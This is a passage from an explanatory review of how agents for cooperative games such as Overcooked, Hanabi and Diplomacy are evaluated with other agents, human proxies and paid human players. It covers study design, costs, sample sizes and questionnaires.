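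The calculation also puts the score with people at a disadvantage. For the agent-only measures, Siu and colleagues used each agent's average over many games, but for the score with people they used each participant's own results from three games with each agent. The order of the cards greatly affects those results, and this noise would weaken the correlation even if people cared about little besides the score. The comparison therefore does not show that testing an agent with other agents reveals more about people's preferences than a careful test with people.

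All the correlations are modest, partly because people disagreed in their ratings. Ratings of agents with near-perfect self-play scores covered almost the whole scale, and a measure that gives each agent a single number can't predict such differences between people. There were also only eight agents, so choosing different ones could change the results considerably.

Discarding a playable card is an obvious mistake. Siu and colleagues estimate that, excluding RandomBot, a rise of one percentage point in how often an agent does this is associated with a nine-point drop in its teamwork rating, about a quarter of the scale. But none of the other seven agents did this in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the data. The study also can't show that the mistakes caused the low ratings, because the agents differed in many other ways.

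### Self-play and human play in Diplomacy

Players in Overcooked and Hanabi share a goal, but in Diplomacy seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18. Players write their orders at the same time, and an order can support another player's unit. Only one player can win, but it's very hard to do so without this kind of help. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

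If nobody wins a game of Diplomacy, researchers often divide the score in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. If four players finish with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, they get about 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. The shares always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players would average about 14% each. This makes Diplomacy a useful test of whether an agent can find allies, but not of whether it leaves the other players better off as a group.

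Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why self-play prepares agents poorly for a game like Diplomacy. Self-play tends towards an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing its own policy alone. In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a player with an equilibrium policy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

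That guarantee no longer holds when players need one another's help. Such games may have a great many equilibria, each with different expectations about who supports whom, and a policy from one may do badly among players who follow another. More computing power doesn't solve this. Bakhtin and colleagues compare the problem to language, where agents that learned to communicate from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

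*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, showed how large the effect can be. Its agent, DORA, learned entirely by self-play and was better than any human at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, a single agent trained on human data lost badly when playing with six copies of DORA, but a single DORA did no better than average when playing with six agents trained on human data.

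Each kind of agent scores poorly when most of the other players are of the other kind. A benchmark with a background population of agents like DORA would therefore give low scores to the agents that play most like people.

### Keeping an agent close to human play

Bakhtin and colleagues' solution was to let an agent improve by self-play while keeping its idea of the other players close to real human behaviour. They started with a policy τ that they had made by behaviour cloning. In planning, each player i maximises

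uᵢ(π) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ(π) is the player's expected score when everyone follows the policies π. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the penalty for departing from human play.

For example, suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B would raise the expected score by 0.02, or two percentage points. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best policy chooses each order with probability proportional to τ × exp(expected score / λ). With λ = 0.1, this policy still chooses A about 88% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses A 55% of the time, and with λ = 0.0001 it practically always chooses B.

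The new agent, Diplodocus, models other players as having a range of λ values, so that some stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue their score. After the first turn, it uses a very low λ for its own moves, so it tries to play the best reply to the fairly human behaviour it expects from others. The researchers trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, each named for the lower of the two λ values it used in training.

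They tested these agents in a population of other agents and then in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each of the 200 games had one agent and six people. The people knew that one player was an agent, but not which one. They received hourly pay regardless of results, which reduced the temptation to collude. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

| Agent | How it trained | Score with other agents | Score with people |
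|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 |
| Diplodocus-High | As above, with a higher minimum penalty | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 |
| BRBot | To beat cloned human players | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 |

Bakhtin and colleagues also rated the 43 participants, human and AI, who had played at least five games, using a version of Elo that accounted for the strength of their opponents. Diplodocus-High came first, Diplodocus-Low third, BRBot sixth and DORA 32nd.

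The agent-only test had put these four agents in nearly the same order. It clearly predicted that Diplodocus would do better than DORA. It's less certain that Diplodocus does better than BRBot with people, because the gap of three or four points is smaller than its standard error of nearly six. Bakhtin and colleagues say so, and add that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. Their contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

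The agent population was unusual because all eight agents either used policies copied from human play or had trained with a penalty for departing from it. The test's success is therefore evidence for testing with human-like agents, but it doesn't show that self-play agents would have worked as well.

The scores also didn't capture some of what makes an agent a good ally. Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played in them. All three named a version of Diplodocus both as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. Diplodocus-High placed first in the tournament, but one expert said it was the agent they would least like to work with because it seemed to be "very much in it for itself".

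### Agents that trained in many kitchens

The strongest evidence for agent-only testing without human data comes from Jha and colleagues' work on Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if an agent had to learn many kitchens instead of one, since this could force it to find more general ways of working together. Jha and colleagues tried this, using a method they call Cross-Environment Cooperation.

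An agent that trains in a single kitchen can memorise a routine, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking something up. The routine works as long as its partner behaves as expected. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens, and trained agents by self-play across them. In a new kitchen, the agent has no memorised routine to follow, so it has to work out where things are and what remains to be done.

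Jha and colleagues left the five standard kitchens out of training and used them for testing. In cross-play, their agent did better than Fictitious Co-Play and a strong self-play method called E3T, although both had trained in those kitchens. A version with some extra training in each test kitchen did better still.

Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, as cross-play had predicted. But E3T, which had done worse in cross-play, scored highest with people. The choice of kitchens could explain part of this reversal, because the cross-play result was an average over all five kitchens and people played in only two.

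People's ratings agreed better with the cross-play results. They rated the new agents best across seven questions, on topics such as adaptability, consistency and how frustrating the agent was. They rated the version with extra training significantly higher than both Fictitious Co-Play and E3T. People also bumped into the original version less than into any other agent. Jha and colleagues suggest that it adapts to its partner even when the partner's plan is poor, which makes it pleasant to work with but lowers the score.

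Cross-play also correctly predicted complete failures. In 100 newly generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents that had trained in a single kitchen scored zero. Teams of people and single-kitchen agents did badly in a kitchen that was new to the agents, and people rated these agents the most frustrating.

### Which agent-only measures have predicted human results

The studies support different conclusions about different measures, and the game matters as well.

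| Game | Agent-only measure | Did it predict results with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Self-play score | No. Agents that excelled with themselves did worse with people than an agent that had trained with a human model (Carroll and colleagues) |
| Overcooked | Score with a human proxy | Yes for the best agent, in two studies, but one exaggerated its lead (Carroll and colleagues; Strouse and colleagues) |
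| Overcooked | Score with varied unfamiliar agents | Yes, for both the highest score and people's preference (Strouse and colleagues) |
| Overcooked | Cross-play score | Partly. It predicted the ratings and the lead over Fictitious Co-Play, but not the highest score (Jha and colleagues) |
| Hanabi | Self-play and same-method cross-play scores | Weakly, for ratings (Siu and colleagues) |
| Hanabi | Other-method cross-play score | No. The two leading agents had low ratings and scored less with people than the Off-Belief agents (Siu and colleagues) |
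| Diplomacy | Score among human-like agents | Yes for the order of three clearly different kinds of agent, though people's games could not firmly separate the top two (Bakhtin and colleagues) |

Hanabi is the hardest case for agent-only testing, probably because so much depends on the hidden meaning of a hint. In Overcooked, a person can see an agent heading for the top pot and move out of its way, but a person who misreads a hint in Hanabi may not find out until a misplayed card loses the team a life. So even if agent-only scores predict how well agents play with people in Overcooked, that is only weak evidence that they will do so in a game that depends heavily on conventions.

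The measures also detect large differences between agents better than small ones. They identified RandomBot, DORA and the agents that could cook in only one kitchen, all of which did badly with people. They were less reliable at distinguishing between good agents, which a benchmark must do to rank its top entries. Each study also covered only a few agents, and researchers usually chose which ones people would play with. Strouse and colleagues based that choice on agent-only results, so nobody knows how the agents they rejected would have done with people.

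Test partners based on human play have the best record so far, with successes in both Overcooked and Diplomacy, but the researchers had to collect recordings of people to build these partners. Strouse and colleagues' results with varied self-play agents are the main sign that a test can sometimes do without such recordings. However, the results come from one game and a method that had trained with very similar partners.

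## Running a test with human players: design, cost and noise

To find out whether agent-only scores predict how well agents play with people, researchers have to recruit players, teach them the game and record what happens. Zhang and colleagues explain how they did this in Overcooked and what they paid, so their study is a useful model for benchmarks with human players.

Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, combines the varied partners of Fictitious Co-Play with the varied kitchens of Jha and colleagues. It trains both the partners and the new agent across many computer-generated kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which is hard without predicting the partner's actions. Zhang and colleagues compared this agent with five other kinds.

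### The procedure, from ethics approval to questionnaire

University researchers normally need approval from an ethics committee before recruiting anyone. The committee checks that participants will know what they are agreeing to and can stop when they like. Zhang and colleagues had approval from their university's committee. A study that involves a company may need approval from more than one committee. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hanabi study approved by committees at the University of Lübeck and at Honda.

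Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people aged 19 to 72 through Prolific, an online service that connects researchers with paid participants. Each participant rated their own experience with Overcooked before starting. Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students aged 18 to 31 at their own university, 23 of whom had never played the game. Scores from two such groups could differ even if both played with the same agent.

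Participants then need a tutorial, because a low score is weak evidence about the agent if the person was still learning the game. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone a practice round.

After the tutorial, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one game of 200 time steps with each of the six kinds of agent. The researchers could therefore compare the agents using the same people, but they had to compare the kitchens using different people.

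Players should not know which agent they are playing with, since they may play differently with one they expect to be good. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) hid this from the 40 people who tested their Overcooked agents. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did so. In the Hanabi study, Attig and colleagues waited until after the games, but not until after the questionnaire, to tell participants whether their partner had been a person or a machine. This protected the scores, but people's opinions of machines could still have affected their answers. It would be safer to tell participants after the questionnaire.

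The order of the agents also has to vary. Zhang and colleagues chose a random order for each person. Kang and colleagues counterbalanced the order, planning it so that no agent benefits from its place in the sequence. With six agents, six orders are enough to put every agent in every position once, and they can be chosen so that each agent also comes directly after each of the others once. Random orders achieve this balance only roughly, which can matter in a small study.

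Training runs vary, so Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with each method, each with its own random seed, and drew one at random for each game. Kang and colleagues used five per method. With only one agent per method, a lucky training run could have made a method look better than it was.

Researchers also have to decide how to score the games before they start. Zhang and colleagues used the average reward. Kang and colleagues tested all five standard kitchens and divided each score by what a basic self-play agent scored there when paired with itself. That agent averaged 158 points in Counter Circuit and 287 in Coordination Ring, so one extra soup, worth 20 points, adds about 0.13 to the adjusted score in Counter Circuit and 0.07 in Coordination Ring. Without this adjustment, kitchens where everyone scores highly would count for more in the average.

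Finally, people answer questions about the agent. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants rated seven statements after each game, including that the agent had adapted to them, that it often got in their way and that it was frustrating. Asking after each game is better than asking at the end of the session, when people may have trouble remembering which of six partners did what.

### What the study cost

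Zhang and colleagues paid each participant 11 dollars. The median session took 34 minutes, and the average pay came to 19.46 dollars an hour. From these figures we can work out the cost of the data:

- 73 people × 11 dollars = 803 dollars in pay
- 73 people × 6 games = 438 games, or episodes
- 803 dollars ÷ 438 episodes = about 1.83 dollars per episode

The researchers spent about 800 dollars comparing six methods with human players in two kitchens. This is a small amount for a research project, but it paid for only about 36 players per kitchen. Each of the 48 trained agents played with about nine people on average, which is too few to say much about any one agent.

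### Whether different tests ranked the agents alike

The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent came first in all three tests, but Zhang and colleagues show the other agents' averages only in charts, and their written results don't establish that the tests agreed on the rest of the ranking. The cross-play and proxy results are also averages over all five kitchens, but people played in only two.

Kang and colleagues also found that their agent had the highest score in all five kitchens, both with human proxies and with people. It had trained with partners that received a penalty for approaching certain states of the game and so had to find other ways to cook.

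Biswas and colleagues tested four existing agents, and their results don't agree nearly as well. The table gives average scores in Counter Circuit.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a human proxy | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 100 | 76 |
| MEP | 100 | 140 | 50 |
| HSP | 120 | 160 | 41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 60 | 100 | 23 |

HSP fell from first place with the proxy to third with people, while COLE rose from joint last to first. Only Fictitious Co-Play was last or joint last in every test. The sample was small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

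The studies may also disagree because Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues were each presenting a new method, and a new method is more likely to be published if it comes first in every test. Biswas and colleagues had no agent of their own in the comparison, so their study is closer to a benchmark, which has to rank other people's agents, including mediocre ones.

### A study with fewer agents and longer games

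*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that sorts the playing styles of artificial partners into types and learns how to respond to each. During a game, it predicts what a partner of each type would do next and gives more weight to the types whose predictions match what its actual partner does. It keeps every type's weight above zero so that it can adjust quickly if the partner changes strategy.

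An agent like this needs time to work out what kind of partner it has. Li and colleagues therefore used four-minute games, which also reduced the effect of chance on each score. The kitchens were more complicated than the standard ones, with two recipes and time limits on orders.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 119 |
| Agents per person | 6 | 3 |
| Kitchens | 2, one per person | 3, one per person |
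| Length of a game | 200 time steps | 2,400 time steps |
| Length of a session | 34 minutes (median) | About 30 minutes |
| Pay per person | 11 dollars | 7 dollars, plus up to 3 for good performance |
| Total pay | 803 dollars | 833 to 1,190 dollars |
| Games | 438 | 357 |
| Pay per game | 1.83 dollars | 2.33 to 3.33 dollars |

A game cost more in the TALENTS study, but it lasted 12 times as many time steps. In both studies, much of the money paid for time outside the games. In the TALENTS study, the three games took 12 of the 30 minutes, and instructions, a solo practice session and questionnaires took the rest.

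Li and colleagues also removed games in which the person was inactive, and questionnaires from people who got "trap" questions wrong, which catch participants who answer without reading. The degrees of freedom in their statistical tests imply that about 86 of the 119 people remained in the analysis of scores and about 64 in the analysis of ratings. If all 119 were paid, each usable game cost between 3.23 and 4.61 dollars.

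TALENTS scored significantly higher with people than the two comparison agents did. People also rated it higher for trust and for how smoothly the team worked, but these differences were significant only against the simpler of the two agents.

The game ran at ten steps per second, but people manage only three or four actions in that time, so the agents were slowed down to match. At full speed, an agent could have earned many points by being quick, whether or not it cooperated well. But Li and colleagues warn that the slower pace may have made it harder for the agents to plan ahead. A benchmark should set one speed for all agents, or its scores will partly reflect how fast each developer let the agent move.

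### What 100 submissions would cost

Suppose a benchmark receives 100 agents and its organisers want people to play with all of them. One person can't play with 100 agents in a session, so the organisers divide the agents into batches. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 73 people play with the six agents in each batch.

If all six agents in every batch were new, the organisers couldn't tell whether a high score in one batch came from a good agent or from a good group of players. They can reduce this problem by using the same reference agent in every batch. This leaves room for five new agents per batch:

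- 100 submissions ÷ 5 = 20 batches
- 20 batches × 803 dollars = 16,060 dollars in pay
- 20 batches × 73 people = 1,460 people, who spend about 830 hours in total

That is about 160 dollars per submission. A sixth of the pay goes on games with the reference agent, which isn't a submission but lets the organisers report how far each submission scored above or below a common standard.

Pay is only part of the cost. The organisers also need to budget for the following:

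- Platform fees. A recruitment service charges for finding participants. A fee of 30% of pay, for example, would add about 4,800 dollars.
- Discarded data. If organisers lost as many players as the TALENTS study did, they would have to recruit about 101 people per batch to keep 73. Pay would rise to about 22,000 dollars.
- Staff. Someone has to write the instructions, run a pilot, answer participants' messages, check the data and deal with complaints.
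- Real-time software. The game has to run in a web browser, record every action and keep working if a connection is slow. At ten steps per second, an agent that acts at every step has a tenth of a second to choose each move.
- Ethics review. The committee has to approve the plan before recruitment starts, and may have to look at it again if the organisers change the game or the questions.
- Delay. A submission has to wait until there are four others to fill its batch, and then until enough people have played.

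The delay may matter more than the money to a well-funded laboratory. Feedback as quick as in the 2023 Melting Pot contest would be impractical if every result required 73 people. A small academic group could easily spend more on staff time than on participants. Organisers can reduce both the delay and the expense by testing only a few of the submissions with people.

### Where the noise comes from

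Two people who play with the same agent may get very different scores. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, teams playing Counter Circuit with Fictitious Co-Play averaged 23 points, but the best team scored 60. With COLE, the average was 76 and the best score was 120. Much of the difference probably comes from skill, since some people had played the game before and most hadn't. If everyone plays with every agent, skilled players raise all the agents' scores, so they have less effect on the differences between agents.

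People also improve during a session. Suppose they gain 5 points with each game they play. An agent always tested sixth would score 25 points more than an equally good agent always tested first, which is more than a soup is worth. Counterbalancing the order of the agents removes this advantage. The organisers can also leave the first game out of the scores, as Siu and colleagues did in their Hanabi study with 241 people.

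Counterbalancing doesn't remove every order effect. A person who has just played with an agent that always walks clockwise may keep walking clockwise in the next game, which will help some agents and hurt others. An average agent may also seem very good after a terrible one. A short practice round between games can weaken these effects, but it lengthens the session. The organisers can also check whether an agent's results depend on which agent came before it.

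Participants differ from one batch to the next. The recruitment service may attract more experienced gamers in some months than in others, or the organisers may switch services. If the new group scores 15 points more with every agent, subtracting the reference agent's score removes the difference. The correction works less well if skilled players raise some agents' scores more than others. For example, a better player might add 25 points to the score of an agent that responds to its partner, but only 5 to the score of one that ignores its partner.

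The last source of noise is the agents' training. Kang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method. Those trained with one method, GAMMA, averaged 143 points in Coordination Ring when playing with copies of themselves, with a standard deviation of 64 between seeds. The variation with people might be larger or smaller, but it could matter in a test meant to detect differences of 20 points.

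More players can't fix this. If each method has k trained agents, and the agents have a standard deviation of σₛ, the variance of the measured difference between two methods is roughly

σ_d²/n + 2σₛ²/k

Here n is the number of people, and σ_d is the standard deviation of the difference between one person's scores with two particular agents. With σ_d = 40, n = 73, σₛ = 20 and k = 8, the standard error is about 11 points. It would still be 10 with unlimited people, so to reduce it further the organisers would need to test more trained agents.

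Variation between seeds adds uncertainty to claims about a training method. If a team submits one finished agent and the benchmark ranks only that agent, this variation adds no uncertainty to the ranking. But the result is then weak evidence of how well the method would work if someone else used it.

### How many people a test needs

The number of people depends on how small a difference the benchmark has to detect. When every person plays with both agents, the usual formula is

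n = ((z_α/2 + z_β) × σ_d / δ)²

δ is the smallest true difference in score that the test should detect, and σ_d is the standard deviation defined above. The two z values come from the normal distribution. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, which finds a difference between equally good agents 5% of the time, z_α/2 is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ, z_β is 0.84.

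Suppose σ_d is 40 points. This is an assumption, and the organisers should replace it with an estimate from a pilot. To detect a difference of 20 points, or one soup, they need

(2.80 × 40 / 20)² ≈ 31.4

people, which rounds up to 32. To detect a difference of 10 points, they need about 126. Halving the difference always requires four times as many people.

The formula also shows why a test needs fewer people if the same people play with both agents. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 40 points with either agent, and the correlation between their scores with the two agents is 0.5. Then σ_d is also 40, because σ_d² = 2 × 40² × (1 − 0.5). Detecting the difference of 20 points takes 32 people if each plays with both agents, but 63 people per agent, or 126 in all, if different people play with each agent.

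This benefit is easy to lose in the analysis. Zhang and colleagues had every person play with all six agents, but they compared the scores with Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different people. For the questionnaire, they used a test that compares each person's own ratings. Doing the same for the scores could probably have detected smaller differences.

A benchmark needs many more people to report separate results for five kitchens than to report a single average. By the formula, a test with 73 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points across both kitchens. Within one kitchen, which has about 36 people, the difference would have to be nearly 19 points for the same chance of detection.

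### Comparing many agents

Comparing every pair of six agents takes 15 tests. If the agents were equally good and the tests were independent, testing each pair at the 5% level would give a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of at least one false finding. The tests aren't quite independent because each agent appears in five pairs, so the true chance is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 15 tests then uses a level of 0.33%, which raises z_α/2 from 1.96 to 2.94. Detecting a difference of 20 points now takes 58 people instead of 32.

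With 100 submissions there are 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 250 false findings if all the agents were equally good. Most pairs are also made up of agents from different batches. To compare these, the organisers have to subtract the reference agent's score from each agent's score in the same batch, then compare the two differences. This adds noise from two groups of people, which doubles the number of people needed in each batch.

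The table shows the number of people needed per batch for 80% power in each test, with σ_d = 40 and a Bonferroni correction where there is more than one test.

| Comparison | To detect 20 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of agents | 32 | 126 |
| All 15 pairs of six agents | 58 | 229 |
| Each of 100 submissions with the reference agent | 75 | 299 |
| All pairs of 100 submissions | 222 | 885 |

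The third comparison needs 75 people per batch, almost the same as the 73 in the study by Zhang and colleagues. With the budget of about 16,000 dollars, the organisers could therefore tell which submissions differ from the reference agent by a soup or more. Comparing every pair of submissions with the same precision would cost about 49,000 dollars in pay, and detecting differences of 10 points between them would cost about 195,000 dollars.

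Some corrections are less strict, such as Holm's method, which Attig and colleagues used. But no correction will produce a reliable ranking from 1 to 100 at this price. It would be more honest to publish each agent's score with its margin of error and treat agents as tied when the data can't separate them.

### Recording who depended on whom

Biswas and colleagues counted exchanges, and they call this count a measure of interdependence. A computer can calculate it from a record of the game, so it requires no extra playing time.

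The calculation starts by describing each action in terms of what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. Picking up an onion from the counter requires that an onion is there. Putting one down makes this true. If player j acts first and player i acts later, the two actions are interdependent when

add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ)

Here add(aⱼ) is the set of facts that j's action makes true, and pre(aᵢ) is the set of facts that i's action requires. In words, j has done something that i's action depends on.

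Biswas and colleagues call an exchange constructive only if it meets two further conditions. The object has to contribute to the goal, as an onion does when it ends up in a served soup. It also can't go in a circle, as it does when two players hand the same onion back and forth.

The results with human players show where the measure is informative. The table gives the average score and the number of constructive exchanges per soup served, calculated from that score at 20 points per soup.

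| Agent | Forced Coordination: score | Forced Coordination: exchanges per soup | Counter Circuit: score | Counter Circuit: exchanges per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 57 | 4.0 | 76 | 0.5 |
| MEP | 44 | 3.9 | 50 | 0.4 |
| HSP | 61 | 4.0 | 41 | 0.7 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 35 | 4.0 | 23 | 0.9 |

In Forced Coordination, one cook has to pass three onions and a dish to the other for every soup. All four agents make almost exactly these four exchanges per soup. The strong correlation of 0.81 between exchanges and score is therefore largely a result of the kitchen's layout, and counting exchanges there adds little information beyond the score.

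In Counter Circuit, where the correlation was only 0.19, the measure does add information. People who played with COLE served the most soups, but they had only one constructive exchange for every two soups, and more than three times as many exchanges led nowhere. The teams with Fictitious Co-Play had the most constructive exchanges per soup and the lowest score. It would be a mistake to rank agents by exchanges alone, because people and agents can depend on each other and still cook very slowly.

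The number of missed openings is easier to interpret. In Counter Circuit, Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted partner that repeatedly left onions on the counter for them. Two of the four agents never used any of these onions, and the best agent ignored about three quarters of them. People had much the same experience with the agents, so a cheap test with a scripted partner could have revealed this weakness before anyone recruited participants.

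Developers may start training for the measure once it counts toward a benchmark score. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive exchanges to the training of three kinds of agent. The agents learned to make more of them, and their task scores stayed about the same. A designer may want this, but an agent could also learn to pass onions that its partner would have fetched more quickly. A benchmark can guard against this by reporting exchanges separately from the score.

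The same records can provide other useful measures. Kang and colleagues counted collisions between the person and the agent per soup delivered. Their new agent had the fewest collisions, and people also rated it the smoothest partner. In a mixed-motive game, the record should also include each person's own points.

### Asking people about the cooperation

Most researchers write their own questions, which makes ratings hard to compare across studies. Attig and colleagues developed two questionnaires that can be used in any study, and tested them with 409 people in three studies. People rate each statement from 1 to 6.

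The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner's behaviour, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team, the partner's contribution and the player's own contribution. Both also have a version for human partners, so researchers can compare an agent with a person.

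In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games with each of three partners: another person, a program with hand-written rules based on human play, and an agent that had learned by playing with that program. The table shows their average ratings.

| Partner | Perceived cooperativity | Team as a whole | Partner's contribution | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
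| Rule-based program | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Learned agent | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.6 |

(The averages for perceived cooperativity include a fifteenth statement that Attig and colleagues later dropped.)

Questionnaire scores for the learned agent differed clearly from those for the other two partners, a person and a rule-based program. The difference between the person and the program was much smaller, and was statistically significant for perceived cooperativity but not for the overall teaming score. A new study would need about 135 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in perceived cooperativity as large as the one Attig and colleagues found. When they answered, participants knew which partner had been human, which may explain some of this difference.

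People rated their own contribution about the same with every partner. Attig and colleagues suggest that people tend to see themselves as cooperative whatever happens, and that Hanabi leaves them little choice about whether to cooperate. The three statements about people's own contribution also agreed poorly with one another, especially in the Hanabi games. If a benchmark includes them in an overall score, a bad partner will look better than it should. The learned agent's overall teaming score was 3.3, although people gave the team 2.8 and the partner 2.4. It would be better to report the ratings of the team, the partner and the person's own contribution separately.

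Attig and colleagues have not yet tested whether the ratings correlate with better results, such as higher scores or fewer mistakes. For now, the questionnaires measure how cooperative a partner seems, which is useful but can't replace a record of what the partner did.

The two questionnaires also take time to complete. Together they have 23 statements, so a person who plays with six agents would give 138 ratings, compared with 42 in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Tired participants may stop reading carefully, and the organisers would then have to discard more of the data they had paid for. With six agents per session, it is probably better to use only the 14 statements on perceived cooperativity, because they concern the partner's behaviour in the game just played.

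## Building artificial players that imitate people

Games with people cost money and take time to arrange, so many researchers test their agents with a human proxy, a model that imitates human players. They usually build it by behaviour cloning from recordings of people playing the game. Once they have built it, running another thousand games costs almost nothing.

### Copying recorded moves

Behaviour cloning treats play as a prediction problem. For a game like Hanabi, it works as follows:

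1. The researchers split each recorded game into one record per player, which lists what the player could observe on each turn and the move they made.
2. A neural network takes a player's observations up to a given turn and assigns a probability to each possible move.
3. The training program compares this prediction with the person's actual move. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to that move. The loss is about 0.22 if p was 0.8, and 2.3 if p was 0.1.
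4. The program adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and repeats this over all the recordings.
5. In a new game, the clone makes the move with the highest probability, or picks one at random according to the probabilities.

This training does not use the game's score, so the clone copies people's mistakes along with their good moves and does not learn which moves help the team.

The amount of data available for training these players varies widely. For Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues trained the test proxy for each kitchen on three to five recordings, each about 1,200 time steps long. Kang and colleagues used the cloning model and recordings that come with the Overcooked software. For Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues had 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games.

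### How small errors add up

People's recorded games mostly contain situations that competent players create. When a clone makes a mistake, it may reach a situation with few recorded examples to learn from. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as covariate shift, meaning that the clone meets different situations from those it learned from.

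Suppose a Hanabi agent trained to imitate people has a 1% chance on each move of making a mistake that people rarely make. A typical two-player game lasts 66 moves, so its chance of finishing without such a mistake is 0.99⁶⁶, or about 52%. If the first mistake raises the chance of another to 20% per move, the agent will make four more on average over the next 20 moves, and three misplayed cards are enough to end the game.

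A partner's moves can also lead a clone into unfamiliar situations. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between imitating one player alone and imitating players who respond to each other. This is a particular problem for a benchmark because the agents being tested may play unlike anyone in the recordings.

Dizdarević and colleagues' clones sometimes failed even when they played with copies of themselves. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. The three-player clones, which had less than half as many recordings to learn from, scored zero in 76% and 66%. They averaged about 5 and 7 points, compared with 22.9 for people in the three-player recordings. A benchmark that used these clones as partners would often give an agent a low score because its partner had failed.

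### Adding practice without losing the human style

The remedy is to let the clone practise by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original cloned policy. The proxy starts as an exact copy of the clone and plays with copies of itself. Training then minimises

L = (1 − λ) × L_RL + λ × D(π_clone ‖ π_proxy)

L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the proxy learns moves that earn the team more points. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Bakhtin and colleagues used in Diplomacy to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the penalty counts.

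Suppose the clone gives a hint 70% of the time in some situation and discards 30% of the time. If the proxy hints 30% of the time and discards 70%, the divergence is 0.34. If the proxy discards 99% of the time, the divergence rises to 2.6. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the proxy almost stops making a move that the clone makes often.

With λ = 1, training ignores the score and only minimizes the divergence, which is already zero at the start, so the proxy remains a fragile clone. With λ = 0, training uses only the score, and the proxy can develop conventions that people don't share, like any other self-play agent.

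Dizdarević and colleagues tested eight values of λ in two-player Hanabi. They started each time from the same clone, which correctly predicted 67.4% of people's moves in unseen games. Each new agent then played 5,000 games with itself.

| λ | People's moves predicted correctly | Games with zero points | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 0 | 143 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 0 | 247 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 0 | 1,351 |
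| 0.13 | 60.5% | 0 | 1,599 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 0 | 1,821 |
| 0.30 | 65.6% | 3 | 1,564 |
| 0.50 | 66.3% | 21 | 1,280 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 113 | 1,166 |

In self-play, the agent with no penalty never scored zero and did better on average than the clone. But it coordinated poorly with the clone, so it had lost much of the human style. Raising λ from 0.20 to 0.70 made the predictions only 3.4 percentage points more accurate, and the agent began to lose whole games again.

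### The four Hanabi proxies

For their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues built two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games. The table shows how often each proxy and its original clone scored zero in self-play.

| Proxy | λ | Zero-score games, clone | Zero-score games, proxy | Proxy's average score | People's moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
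| First two-player | 0.30 | 11.4% | 0.10% | 22.6 | 63% |
| Second two-player | 0.20 | 17.7% | 0.04% | 23.0 | 63% |
| First three-player | 0.10 | 75.8% | 0.34% | 20.9 | 43% |
| Second three-player | 0.15 | 66.0% | 0.20% | 21.2 | 44% |

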